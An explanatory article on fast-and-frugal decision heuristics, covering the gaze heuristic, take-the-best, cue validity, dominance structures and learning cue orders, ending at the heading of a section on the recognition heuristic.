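# Fast-and-frugal heuristics and their errors in slightly irregular environments

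## What a fast-and-frugal heuristic is

A fast-and-frugal heuristic is a simple rule for making a decision or judgement from little information. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call such a rule fast because it takes little computation, and frugal because the person using it looks up only some of the available information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin have studied these rules since the 1990s.

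The gaze heuristic is a rule for catching a ball that is already high in the air. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three steps. The fielder fixes their gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The fielder can ignore the ball's initial distance, speed and launch angle, along with air resistance, wind and spin, which a physicist would use to compute the landing point. The heuristic works because a constant angle keeps the ball's height in a fixed proportion to its distance from the fielder, so both reach zero together.

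The rule fails early in the flight because the angle starts near zero. A fielder trying to hold it there would have to back away as the ball climbed, even if the ball was about to drop in front of them. Gigerenzer and Brighton repair the rule by changing only the third step, so that the fielder adjusts their speed to keep the image of the ball rising at a constant rate. The fielder runs back if the image speeds up and runs in if it slows down.

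The repaired rule is based on a result that Seville Chapman published in 1968. Suppose the ball flies in a parabola and lands after T seconds. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder is running at a steady speed that will get them to the landing point just as the ball lands, the horizontal distance between them and the ball is c(T − t), where c is the speed at which the gap closes. Dividing height by distance gives gt/(2c), which is the tangent of the gaze angle and grows in proportion to time. So if the tangent rises at a constant rate, the fielder is on course, although they have computed neither T nor the landing point.

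Real balls do not fly in parabolas, but most come close enough for the repaired rule to work. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) simulated long fly balls with realistic air resistance, and a fielder following the rule still ran a smooth path to the right spot. Very high pop-ups, which a batter hits by catching the underside of the ball, gave a different result because their paths are far from parabolic. The ball leaves the bat steeply with heavy backspin, and the spin produces a force at right angles to the ball's motion, called the Magnus force. On a pop-up this force is stronger than air resistance. It slows the ball's forward travel on the way up and speeds it up again on the way down, so the path comes to a point or even makes a loop near the top.

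McBeath and colleagues then worked out how an infielder following the rule would run. With the bat 1.6 inches off centre, the fielder runs in too far and lurches backwards in the last second. At 1.5 inches, the fielder goes back, then forward, then back again. The ball's path is wildest at 1.7 inches, where it makes a full loop, but the fielder's run is fairly smooth because the ball lands only about 30 feet from home plate, well in front of the fielder. The researchers computed these runs rather than tracking them in games, but former major-league infielders told them that the model matched their experience. Major-league games average nearly five pop-ups of all kinds, and teams drill for them, yet infielders never seem to get as good at the highest ones as outfielders get at fly balls. McBeath and colleagues suspect that players learn their technique in youth leagues, where few pop-ups go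 above fifty feet and nearly all follow a roughly parabolic path.

### Slightly irregular environments

The infielder faces a slightly irregular environment, which mostly has the structure a heuristic relies on but departs from it in a minority of cases. This can happen in at least four ways.

- Cue weights can break: the piece of information that a person checks first usually counts for more than everything after it put together, but sometimes the later pieces add up to more.
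- There can be rare exceptions, such as the towering pop-up among ordinary fly balls.
- The environment can change over time, so that a regularity someone learned from past cases holds for fewer of the new ones.
- Someone can select or manipulate the cases, as an opponent does who has worked out which rule you use.

An irregularity that hurts one strategy may barely affect another. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated fielders that followed versions of Chapman's rule with others that predicted the landing point from a model of the ball's flight. Air resistance barely affected Chapman's rule, but it caused large errors for the predictors when their model left it out or assumed the wrong amount. The best versions of Chapman's rule coped with low and medium random noise in the ball's path and in the fielder's vision and movements, but they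 got worse at the highest noise setting, where the predictors did much better. Neither approach was better when averaged over all the conditions.

The gaze heuristic can also work when the target deliberately evades its pursuer. Gigerenzer and Gray (2017), in *A Simple Heuristic Successfully Used by Humans, Animals, and Machines*, describe a continually updated version that hawks use to follow swerving ducks and that British pilots used in the Second World War to intercept German aircraft. It works because the pursuer keeps taking new readings and can correct earlier mistakes. A person who judges only once which of two cities is larger can't make such corrections, which is one reason to expect irregularities to matter more for judgements than for catching.

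There is also some doubt about whether fielders use the rule at all. Under ordinary conditions, a fielder who follows it and one who predicts the landing point run almost the same path. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) separated the two strategies by testing people in virtual reality with gravity raised or lowered by 10%. Among the eleven people analysed, stronger gravity bent the running paths away from the ball, whereas the angle rule calls for running in. A model that combines the visual angles with an assumed value for gravity fitted the paths better than the angle rule, even when the rule had extra adjustable parameters. The experiment was small, with three-metre runs and no feedback on success, but it is decent evidence that catchers use some knowledge of gravity. It also weakens Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that a single variable is enough to explain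 what players do. Höfer and colleagues' simulations support the separate claim that a player could catch a fly ball using the angle alone.

### Simon, Kahneman and Tversky, and Gigerenzer

The habit of studying a rule together with its surroundings goes back to Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, or how people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Simon compared the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Gigerenzer writes in *Why Heuristics Work* that someone who studies only one blade will not find out why scissors cut so well. For the fielder, the rule is one blade and the near-parabolic flight of most balls is the other.

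Simon saw a heuristic as a respectable tool for finding a good-enough answer where nobody can compute the best one, as in chess. The word acquired a worse reputation in the 1970s. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people questions that have a correct answer in logic or probability theory and found that many got them wrong in the same direction. They explained the errors by heuristics such as availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). In their best-known problem, people read a description of a woman named Linda that hints that she is a feminist. Most then rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", which can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

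Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, complains that when people's judgments departed from a norm, Kahneman and Tversky always blamed the mind and never the norm. He says he is a party to the dispute, so his account should be read with that in mind. He and Brighton concede elsewhere that the other side repeatedly described heuristics as sometimes good and sometimes bad.

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Two thirds of the participants chose the first position for most of the five, but all five are more common in third place. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that most consonants are more common in first place, so the experimenters had picked an unrepresentative sample. Somebody who answered "first" for every consonant would be right about most consonants but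 wrong about all five in the test. Testing people on exceptions is a good way to find out which rule they follow, as Aguado and López-Moliner did with altered gravity, but a poor way to find out how well the rule works for them. The letter test may not have identified the rule either, because when Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the study in 1998 with many more letters, neither the speed nor the number of words that came to mind predicted people's answers.

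Gigerenzer's own programme grew out of objections like these. He wants researchers to state heuristics precisely enough to run as a computer program and to test them against rival methods. He regards "availability" and "representativeness" (judging by similarity) as labels that can explain any result after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that researchers can measure representativeness empirically and so need not define it in advance. The programme's second main idea is ecological rationality, Gigerenzer's name for the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment where it is used. He coined the term because economists had adopted "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation under constraints, and researchers who study bias had adopted it to mean irrationality.

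### Cues, validity and the parts of a heuristic

Much of the research uses a task called paired comparison, in which a person decides which of two options has the higher value on some unknown quantity, called the criterion. If the question is which of two cities has more inhabitants, the criterion is population. A cue is a piece of information about an option that helps to predict the criterion. In a study of German cities that Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996, one cue was whether the city had a football team in the top league. In the simplest models a cue has only two values, 1 and 0, where 1 points to a higher criterion value.

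Cues differ in how far a person can trust them. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, defines the validity v of a cue as

v = C / (C + W),

where C is the number of correct inferences and W the number of wrong ones among the pairs in which the two options differ on the cue. Suppose that three cities out of ten have a top-league team. Then 21 of the 45 possible pairs consist of one city with a team and one without. If the city with the team is the larger one in 18 of those 21 pairs, the validity of the cue is 18/21, or about 0.86. The other 24 pairs do not enter the calculation, so a cue can have a high validity and seldom be of any use. If only the largest of the ten cities had a team, the validity would be a perfect 1, and the cue would settle 9 pairs out of 45.

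A heuristic for paired comparison has three parts, which Gigerenzer and Brighton call building blocks. A search rule sets the order in which to look up cues, a stopping rule sets when to stop looking, and a decision rule sets how to choose based on the cues found. In the take-the-best heuristic, for example, a person looks up cues in order of validity, stops at the first cue on which the options differ, and chooses the option with the value 1 on that cue.

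The parts of a heuristic can be swapped for others, as with the third step of the gaze heuristic. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's example, a red deer stag sizes up a rival by first comparing roars, then walking alongside him, and only then locking antlers. Fighting is the most valid cue but comes last because the stag searches cues in order of accessibility, not validity. Someone new to a task, who does not yet know which cues are good, may do better with a different stopping rule that ends the search once two cues favour the same option.

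In many environments, someone who stops at the first useful cue makes the same choice they would have made after considering the rest. Gigerenzer reports a count that Şimşek made in 2013 across 51 real data sets, from biology to business. Şimşek counted the pairs of options for which the structure of the data guarantees that stopping at the first distinguishing cue gives the same choice as a linear rule, which multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. In the median data set, the guarantee held for 90% of the pairs, which is roughly what "slightly irregular" means in numbers. In the remaining 10%, the two methods may or may not agree, and even when they agree, both can be wrong.

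### Fitting and predicting

A rule's measured accuracy depends on which cases it is tested on. Testing it on the cases used to set its weights or cue order measures how well it fits, while testing it on new cases measures how well it predicts. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the difference with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 observations. The higher the degree, the more flexible the curve and the smaller its error on the sample. On new observations, the error fell until degree 4 and then rose, because the more flexible curves also fitted chance variation in the 30 sampled days.

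Complex methods for combining cues run the same risk. Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise 20 studies in which multiple regression, the usual statistical method for weighting cues, fitted known cases very well but predicted new ones less accurately than two simple heuristics. Comparing the methods on known cases alone would have hidden this. The standard remedy is cross-validation, which fits each method to one part of the data and tests it on the rest.

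However, cross-validation with a random split of one data set does not test a rule in a changed environment, because both halves contain the same irregularities in about the same proportion. A rule can pass and still fail a year later, after the environment has shifted or someone has begun to choose the cases with the rule in mind.

Relying on such rules raises two questions. The first is when they err, and in particular how much damage a small share of irregular cases can do. The second is whether people who use them give up accuracy to save effort. Many psychologists have taken this tradeoff for a general law, but Gigerenzer denies that it is one.

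## Take-the-best: deciding on the first cue that differs

A person using take-the-best decides each paired comparison on a single cue, so it is fairly easy to work out when the rule will fail. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, designed it as a model of how people judge from memory which of two cities has more inhabitants. The name is short for "take the best, ignore the rest". The rule has five steps.

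1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess. If you have heard of both, go on.
2. Recall the values of both cities on the most valid cue.
3. Check whether the cue separates the cities, meaning that one has a positive value and the other has a negative or unknown one.
4. If it does, stop searching. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the next most valid cue.
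5. Choose the city with the positive value. If you run out of cues, guess.

Step 1 is useful only where the things people have heard of tend to rank higher on the criterion. Elsewhere a person skips it.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine yes/no cues. The table lists the cues in order of validity, with the share of all city pairs each cue separates and its values for Hamburg and Cologne.

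| Cue | Validity | Pairs separated | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | no | no |
| Once an exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | 30% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | 38% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | 34% | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | 51% | yes | yes |
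| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | no | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | no | no |

Someone who knows all this finds no difference between Hamburg and Cologne on the first four cues. On the fifth, Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not, so they stop and choose Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg had 1,652,363 inhabitants and Cologne 953,551. The next cue favors Cologne. Counting the positive values across all the cues gives a tie, with five for each city. Weighting each cue by its validity also favors Hamburg, but only by 4.04 to 4.02, and it takes much more work.

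The rule wrongly picks Dortmund as larger than Essen. Both were exposition sites and neither is the national capital, so the choice depends on the football cue. Dortmund had a top-league team and Essen did not, but Essen was slightly larger, with 626,973 inhabitants against 599,055. The football cue has a validity of 0.87, so it points to the smaller city in 13% of the pairs that it separates.

### The German cities competition

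Gigerenzer and Goldstein wanted to know how much accuracy a person loses by stopping so early. They asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would beat take-the-best, and entered five of the suggestions in a competition. Tallying counts each city's positive cue values. Weighted tallying multiplies each positive value by its cue's validity before adding. Two linear models also subtract points for negative values, one with equal weights and the other weighted by validity. The fifth method, multiple regression, takes account of correlations between cues.

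The researchers tested the strategies on simulated people who recognised anywhere from 0 to 83 cities and knew 0, 10, 20, 50, 75 or 100% of the facts about the cities they recognised. They created 500 people for each combination, and each person answered all 3,403 possible pairs, for a total of about 858 million answers. When a simulated person recognised only one city in a pair, that city was the larger one about 80% of the time, a figure the researchers took from a pilot study of 26 Chicago undergraduates. The five rival strategies could use recognition as a tenth cue.

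| Method | Correct, all levels of knowledge | Correct, all cue values known | Cue values looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 69.1% | 5.9 |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8% | 69.3% | 20 |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 69.4% | 20 |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 69.1% | 20 |
| Linear model, validities as weights | 62.3% | 62.5% | 20 |
| Linear model, equal weights | 62.1% | 62.2% | 20 |

Take-the-best tied with the best of its rivals while using less than a third of the information. Both linear models did worse because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over one they knew well, a problem that has little to do with weights. Most cities have more negative cue values than positive ones, so a well-known city can score lower than an unknown one. When the researchers made these models always choose the recognised city, the gap disappeared.

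The regression used the true populations of all the cities, including unrecognised ones, so the competition tested how well strategies fit known cases rather than how well they predict new ones. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say they can't be sure they included the strongest rival strategies. While the article was in proof, they learned that regression does slightly better if it predicts a city's rank instead of its population.

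They also tried two simpler variants. Minimalist looks up the cues in random order, and take-the-last starts with whichever cue settled the previous question. These variants scored 64.7% and 64.5%, about a point below take-the-best. But in an early run, take-the-last had beaten everything else by some 10 percentage points. The researchers had presented the pairs in a systematic order, starting with the largest city paired with each of the others in turn. A cue that had just favoured the largest city would probably favour it again, so reusing the last cue worked well. When the researchers reran the competition with the same cities and cues but with the pairs in random order, the advantage vanished.

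### Twenty data sets

One set of cities can't show much about a rule in general. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein extended the test to 20 data sets, on subjects such as dropout rates in Chicago high schools, homelessness rates in American cities and the sleep of mammals. In these studies, mentioned earlier, regression fitted known cases very well but predicted new ones less accurately than two simple heuristics. The researchers cross-validated the methods by splitting each data set in half 1,000 times. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages.

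| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression lost nine points between known and new cases, while the others lost four each, because its estimated weights vary more from sample to sample (they have higher variance). Few people had expected it to fall behind take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to compare the two, the audiences consistently guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

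The three-point lead over regression came from tests in which the researchers had turned many numerical cues, such as a city's average temperature, into yes/no cues. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, report that when the methods could use the original numbers, regression rose from 68% to 76% and take-the-best from 71% to 76%. They also report 73% for naive Bayes, which combines all the yes/no cues by the rules of probability as if the cues were independent. That is two points better than take-the-best with the same cues. On this evidence, take-the-best is on average about as accurate as good complex methods, though not reliably more accurate, and needs far less information.

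### Three structures that make the rule agree with a linear rule

A person who looks up one cue and ignores the others would seem bound to lose something, so it is worth asking why the loss is so small. Much of the answer comes from comparing take-the-best with a linear rule. Suppose that a linear rule has positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, from largest to smallest, and that a person searches the cues in that same order. Let Δ₁ be option A's value on the first cue minus option B's, and likewise for the other cues. The linear rule chooses A if

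w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + …

is greater than zero, and B if it is less. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, reviews three structures that guarantee the same choice from both rules.

The most obvious case is **dominance**, where option A is at least as good as option B on every cue and better on at least one. If A has the values (1, 0, 1) and B has (0, 0, 1), no set of positive weights can put B ahead. Someone using take-the-best will also choose A, since the first cue on which the two differ must favour A.

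**Cumulative dominance** covers many more pairs than simple dominance but requires the cue weights to decrease. Option A cumulatively dominates B if A's running total of cue values, starting with the most important cue, is never lower than B's and is higher at least once. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, give the example of (1, 0, 1) against (0, 1, 1). The running totals are 1, 1, 2 for A and 0, 1, 2 for B. A does not simply dominate B because it is worse on the second cue. It still wins under any decreasing weights, because the first cue, on which A is better, has more weight than the second.

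The reason becomes clear if the weighted sum for three cues is written in another way:

(w₁ − w₂)Δ₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + w₃(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃).

Multiplying this out gives back the original sum. When the weights decrease, none of the three multipliers is negative, and each one multiplies A's lead in one of the running totals. If none of those leads is negative either, the whole sum can't be negative.

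Şimşek's example is two piles of American coins, where the weights are the values of the coins. One pile has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, but its running totals are 6, 10 and 12 against 3, 8 and 9. It must be worth more, and you can tell without knowing what any of the coins is worth, as long as you know their order. (It is worth $8.20 against $5.60.)

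Weights are **noncompensatory** when each is greater than the sum of all later ones, as with 4, 2 and 1. The condition depends only on the weights, so it doesn't vary from pair to pair. With these weights, (1, 0, 0) scores 4 and (0, 1, 1) scores 3, so the first option wins even though neither cumulatively dominates (their running totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 2). When cues are yes/no and weights are noncompensatory, later cues can never overturn the first difference, so take-the-best and the weighted sum agree on every possible pair.

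### The odds condition

Agreeing with a linear rule is useful only if the linear rule is good. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, assumed that the cues are independent once you know the options' values on the criterion. Roughly, if you already know which city is larger, learning that the football cue points the right way tells you nothing about whether the train cue does. Under this assumption, no method that uses the same cues can beat naive Bayes, which is equivalent to a linear rule.

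Suppose that cue 1 favours A and that cues 2 and 3 favour B. If A is in fact larger, cue 1 is right and the others are wrong, and the probability of this is proportional to v₁(1 − v₂)(1 − v₃), where v is validity. If B is larger, the corresponding figure is (1 − v₁)v₂v₃. Dividing one by the other shows that A is the better bet whenever

v₁/(1 − v₁) > v₂/(1 − v₂) × v₃/(1 − v₃).

The odds that a cue is right are v/(1 − v). A cue with a validity of 0.8 has odds of 4, because it is right four times for every time it is wrong. Take-the-best is therefore optimal if the odds of each cue are greater than the product of the odds of all later cues. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this condition holds exactly when the logarithms of the odds form noncompensatory weights.

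Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 meet the condition, because the odds are 9, 2.33 and 1.5, and 9 is well above 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5. Validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 don't, because the odds are 4, 3 and 2.33, and 4 is less than 3 × 2.33 = 7. When the best cue disagrees with the other two, the odds are 4 to 7 that it is right, so a person who follows it will be right only 4 times in 11, or 36%.

The German cities clearly violate the condition, because the football cue has odds of 6.7, while the next two cues have odds of about 3.5 and 3.3, which multiply to nearly 12. Take-the-best still tied with its best rivals there, so it can do well even when the condition fails. The cues in that environment also correlate with one another, and in that case the condition no longer determines which method is best. Katsikopoulos and Martignon found that, for dependent cues, take-the-best tends to beat tallying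 when there are about as many cues and options as a person could handle, but that tallying and even minimalist can do better.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives a similar rule by assuming that a person is unsure how reliable the cues are. It concludes that such a person does best to take the cues in order of validity and stop after a limited number. If all the cues are equally valid, the same derivation leads to tallying.

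### One broken weight

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the linear rule. Changing the weights to 4, 2.5 and 2 makes them disagree in one case, because the first weight is now less than the sum of the other two (2.5 + 2 = 4.5). The second weight is still greater than the third, so there are no other disagreements. The table lists all eight combinations of three yes/no cues, from lowest to highest as ranked by take-the-best, with the total for each under both sets of weights.

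| Cue values | Total with 4, 2, 1 | Total with 4, 2.5, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | **4.5** |
| 1, 0, 0 | 4 | **4** |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 8.5 |

With the weights 4, 2 and 1, the totals rise steadily from 0 to 7. With the new weights, they rise except at one point, where (0, 1, 1) has a higher total than (1, 0, 0). Take-the-best and the linear rule disagree only on that pair.

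Suppose that the linear total is the true criterion, so that every disagreement is a mistake by the person using take-the-best. Suppose also that the three cues are independent and each is present half the time. Then the 8 × 8 = 64 ways of drawing one cue combination for option A and one for option B are equally likely. The pair that take-the-best gets wrong comes up in two of the 64, once with (1, 0, 0) as option A and once with it as option B, so the person errs on about 3% of pairs. Each error is also small, because the chosen option's total is only 0.5 below the other's, while two non-identical options differ by about 3.3 on average.

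The error rate depends heavily on which pairs a person meets. Consider only non-identical pairs whose totals differ by less than 1. There are three of them:

- 2 against 2.5, where take-the-best picks the larger;
- 4 against 4.5, where it picks the smaller;
- 6 against 6.5, where it picks the larger.

The person errs on 1 in 3 of these close calls, about ten times the overall rate. Someone who knows the person's rule can make them err every time by offering only (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1), even though the weights haven't changed and the rule would still be right on 31 in 32 randomly sampled pairs.

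With three yes/no cues and decreasing weights, the rule never errs on any other pair, because they all have simple or cumulative dominance or consist of identical options. Making the weights more equal increases only the size of the error. With weights of 4, 3.9 and 3.8, the person still errs on 1 pair in 32, but the option they choose is worse by 3.7 instead of 0.5.

More cues leave more room for error. If cues are independent and each is present half the time, a single cue favors option B over option A in one pair out of four, so A is at least as good as B on all k cues with probability (3/4)ᵏ. The same holds for B. Both cases include the (1/2)ᵏ of pairs that are identical, so the share of pairs with simple dominance or identical options is 2(3/4)ᵏ − (1/2)ᵏ. Dominance protects the person from error in these pairs. A similar but longer count gives the share for cumulative dominance.

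| Number of cues | Simple dominance or identical | Cumulative dominance or identical | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 97% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 87% | 13% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% | 33% |

The last column gives the maximum rate at which take-the-best can disagree with a linear rule with decreasing weights. The actual rate depends on the weights and is zero if they are noncompensatory. Baucells Alibés and colleagues reach the same general conclusion for a version of take-the-best that handles more than two options. When there are many cues, simple dominance is too rare to explain the rule's success, but cumulative dominance is still common enough to explain a good part of it.

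*Take-the Best and Other Simple Strategies* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compares take-the-best with other simple rules theoretically. Take-the-best works well in many environments with three to five yes/no cues. As the cue weights move further from the noncompensatory pattern, hybrids that combine it with equal weighting do better.

### How often natural data sets have these structures

Independent cues with neat weights are an idealisation, so Şimşek looked for the three structures in the 51 real data sets mentioned earlier, which had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues each. For each data set, Şimşek trained a linear rule by regression, with a penalty on large weights to keep it from fitting chance variation, and applied it to pairs not used in training. This was a stronger benchmark than ordinary regression, which was about a point less accurate on average. Şimşek analysed the data sets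 twice, once with the original cues, which were mostly numeric, and once with each numeric cue split at the median into a yes/no cue.

Noncompensatory weights were rare. On average, 17% of the linear rules trained on yes/no cues had them. In 32 of the 51 data sets fewer than 1% did, and in nine more than half did. If deciding on one cue worked well only with noncompensatory weights, take-the-best would fail in most environments.

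But stopping at the first cue that differed usually gave the same answer as the linear rule. The table shows the mean, median and worst result across the data sets.

| | Yes/no cues: mean | median | worst | Numerical cues: mean | median | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 51% | 54% | 7% | 25% | 16% | 0% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 87% | 89% | 61% | 58% | 62% | 11% |
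| Pairs where stopping early gives the linear rule's answer | 93% | 96% | 77% | 83% | 85% | 49% |
| Accuracy of stopping early, relative to the linear rule | 98% | 100% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 51% |

With noncompensatory weights, stopping at the first cue that differs gives the linear rule's answer on every possible pair. But a person needs the right answer only on the pairs they actually meet, and in most of those the later cues don't all oppose the first. With weights of 4, 2.5 and 2, which are not noncompensatory, stopping early still gives the linear rule's answer 31 times out of 32.

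The median of 89% for cumulative dominance with yes/no cues is probably the source of the 90% that Gigerenzer cites from Şimşek's count. If so, the 90% applies to data in which every cue has already been reduced to yes or no. With numerical cues the median falls to 62%. Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014), in *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, found something similar in simulated choices. With yes/no attributes, a majority of choice problems frequently had an option that cumulatively dominated the others, but with continuous attributes only a minority did. They warn against assuming that one exists.

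In a typical data set with yes/no cues, a person who stops early chooses differently from the linear rule on about 4% of pairs but loses less than half a percent of its accuracy. The loss is small because the linear rule is often wrong on the pairs where the two disagree, and the person who stops early is then right. On average, the linear rule was right on 74% of pairs with yes/no cues and 79% with numerical ones. In some data sets, the person who stopped early was more accurate, by as much as 4% with yes/no cues and 11% with numerical ones.

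The worst cases are much worse than the averages. In one data set with yes/no cues, the person who stopped early reached only 79% of the linear rule's accuracy, and in one with numerical cues, only 51%. The linear rule was right on at most 98% of pairs in every numerical data set, so the person in that second case was right about half the time at most, which is no better than guessing. Someone who chose this strategy because it works well on average would have no warning that they were in such an environment.

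In Şimşek's analysis, the decision maker searched the cues in order of their weights in the linear rule and also took each cue's direction from that rule. Take-the-best orders cues by validity, which can give a different order and a better or worse result. Şimşek states that the results show what a simple rule can achieve with a suitable cue order, not that any particular rule achieves it.

### Wrong cue orders

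Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected in 2002 that take-the-best looks simple only because somebody has already worked out the order of the cues. Calculating the validities of nine cues for 83 cities takes 9 × 3,403 = 30,627 comparisons, and the order of validity may still not be the best one. Nine cues can be arranged in 362,880 ways, and finding the best arrangement, or even one close to it, is a difficult computational problem. Schmitt and Martignon (2005) examine it in *On the Accuracy of Bounded Rationality*.

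Minimalist models a person who knows which way each cue points but not the order of the cues. In the 20 data sets it was 65% accurate on new cases, against 71% for take-the-best. With the German cities it was about one point less accurate on average, and about four points less accurate for a person who knew everything. These losses are moderate, so a partly wrong order ought to reduce accuracy less.

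Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig tested this by having the methods learn from very few examples. From each of 19 of the 20 data sets, they drew between 2 and 10 objects at random, estimated everything from those objects alone, and tested the methods on the remaining objects. They repeated this 5,000 times for each sample size. Ten objects made up about 15% of a data set on average, and two objects about 3%.

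The version of take-the-best that used the original numbers did best at every sample size from three objects up. With only two objects, tallying was slightly ahead. After learning from seven objects, take-the-best was right on 74% of new pairs, only two points below its accuracy after learning from half of all the objects. From five objects up, it beat the next best method by at least five points. Regression did poorly with so little data. With yes/no cues it never did better than minimalist, and with the original numbers it needed nine objects to overtake tallying.

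Extreme validity estimates harm take-the-best less than naive Bayes, because take-the-best uses only the order of the validities. Someone who has seen two cities has made one comparison, so each cue that separated them has a validity of either 1 or 0. When naive Bayes multiplies these numbers, it usually gets zero for both options and has to guess. It scored 50%, which is chance. Katsikopoulos and colleagues then estimated validity as (C + 1)/(C + W + 2), with C correct and W wrong inferences as before, so that one correct inference out of one gives a validity of 2/3 instead of 1. This raised naive Bayes's score to 58%.

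Take-the-best did well even though its cue orders were mostly wrong. With samples of two to eight objects, the estimated order was more likely to misplace all three of the most valid cues than to place even one of them correctly. The correlation between the accuracy of the order and the accuracy of the answers never exceeded 0.2. The direction of each cue, meaning whether a higher value goes with a higher or a lower value of the criterion, mattered more. With two objects, the correlation between the number of correct directions and the accuracy of the answers was between 0.6 and 0.7. Directions are also easier to learn than the order. The probability of getting one right was about 0.6 after two objects and 0.8 after ten.

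Order still mattered a little, since minimalist used the same cue directions and did worse. The probability that the first cue a person looked up was the most valid one was 0.17 after a sample of two objects and 0.56 after ten, compared with 0.13 by chance.

A person who has seen no examples has to guess the directions and order of the cues. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig asked 50 students in Berlin about 51 cues in ten of the data sets. For each cue, the students said whether a higher value would go with a higher or lower value of the criterion, and they ranked the cues by usefulness. They got 67% of the directions right. The researchers then ran take-the-best with each student's own directions and order, and also with the majority's directions, ordering the cues from the largest majority to the smallest.

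| Source of the directions and cue order | All 10 data sets | 7 intuitive ones | 3 counterintuitive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from half of the objects | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| One student's guesses | 58% | 65% | 42% |
| Majority of the students | 60% | 68% | 42% |

In the seven data sets where the students' guesses about direction were mostly good, the majority did as well as someone who had studied half the cases. In the other three, on mammals' sleep, highway accidents and fuel consumption, guessing was worse than tossing a coin. For example, the students expected more accidents on road segments with higher speed limits, but those segments had fewer. Pooling their opinions didn't help there, because most of them made the same mistake. The researchers sorted the data sets into intuitive and counterintuitive ones after seeing the guesses, which exaggerates the contrast between the two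 groups (68% and 42%). The loss of 8 to 10 points across all ten data sets doesn't depend on that sorting.

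## The recognition heuristic: choosing the option you have heard of

The first step of take-the-best, choosing the only option you have heard of, can also serve as a rule on its own. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out when this recognition heuristic succeeds and when it fails. They treat recognition as all or nothing, so a person either has or hasn't come across a name before, and anything else they know about it makes no difference. Someone who has heard of both options, or of neither, can't use the rule.

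The idea came out of a failed experiment. Ulrich Hoffrage, a member of Gigerenzer's group, needed an easy and a hard set of questions for German students, so he asked about the populations of German cities and American cities, respectively. The students scored slightly higher on the American cities. Goldstein recalls in *The recognition heuristic* (2011), a joint review with Gigerenzer, that the group spent days working out why. The students had heard of too many German cities for recognition to help, but with American cities they could often pick the only name they knew.

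### Why a familiar name tends to mean a large city

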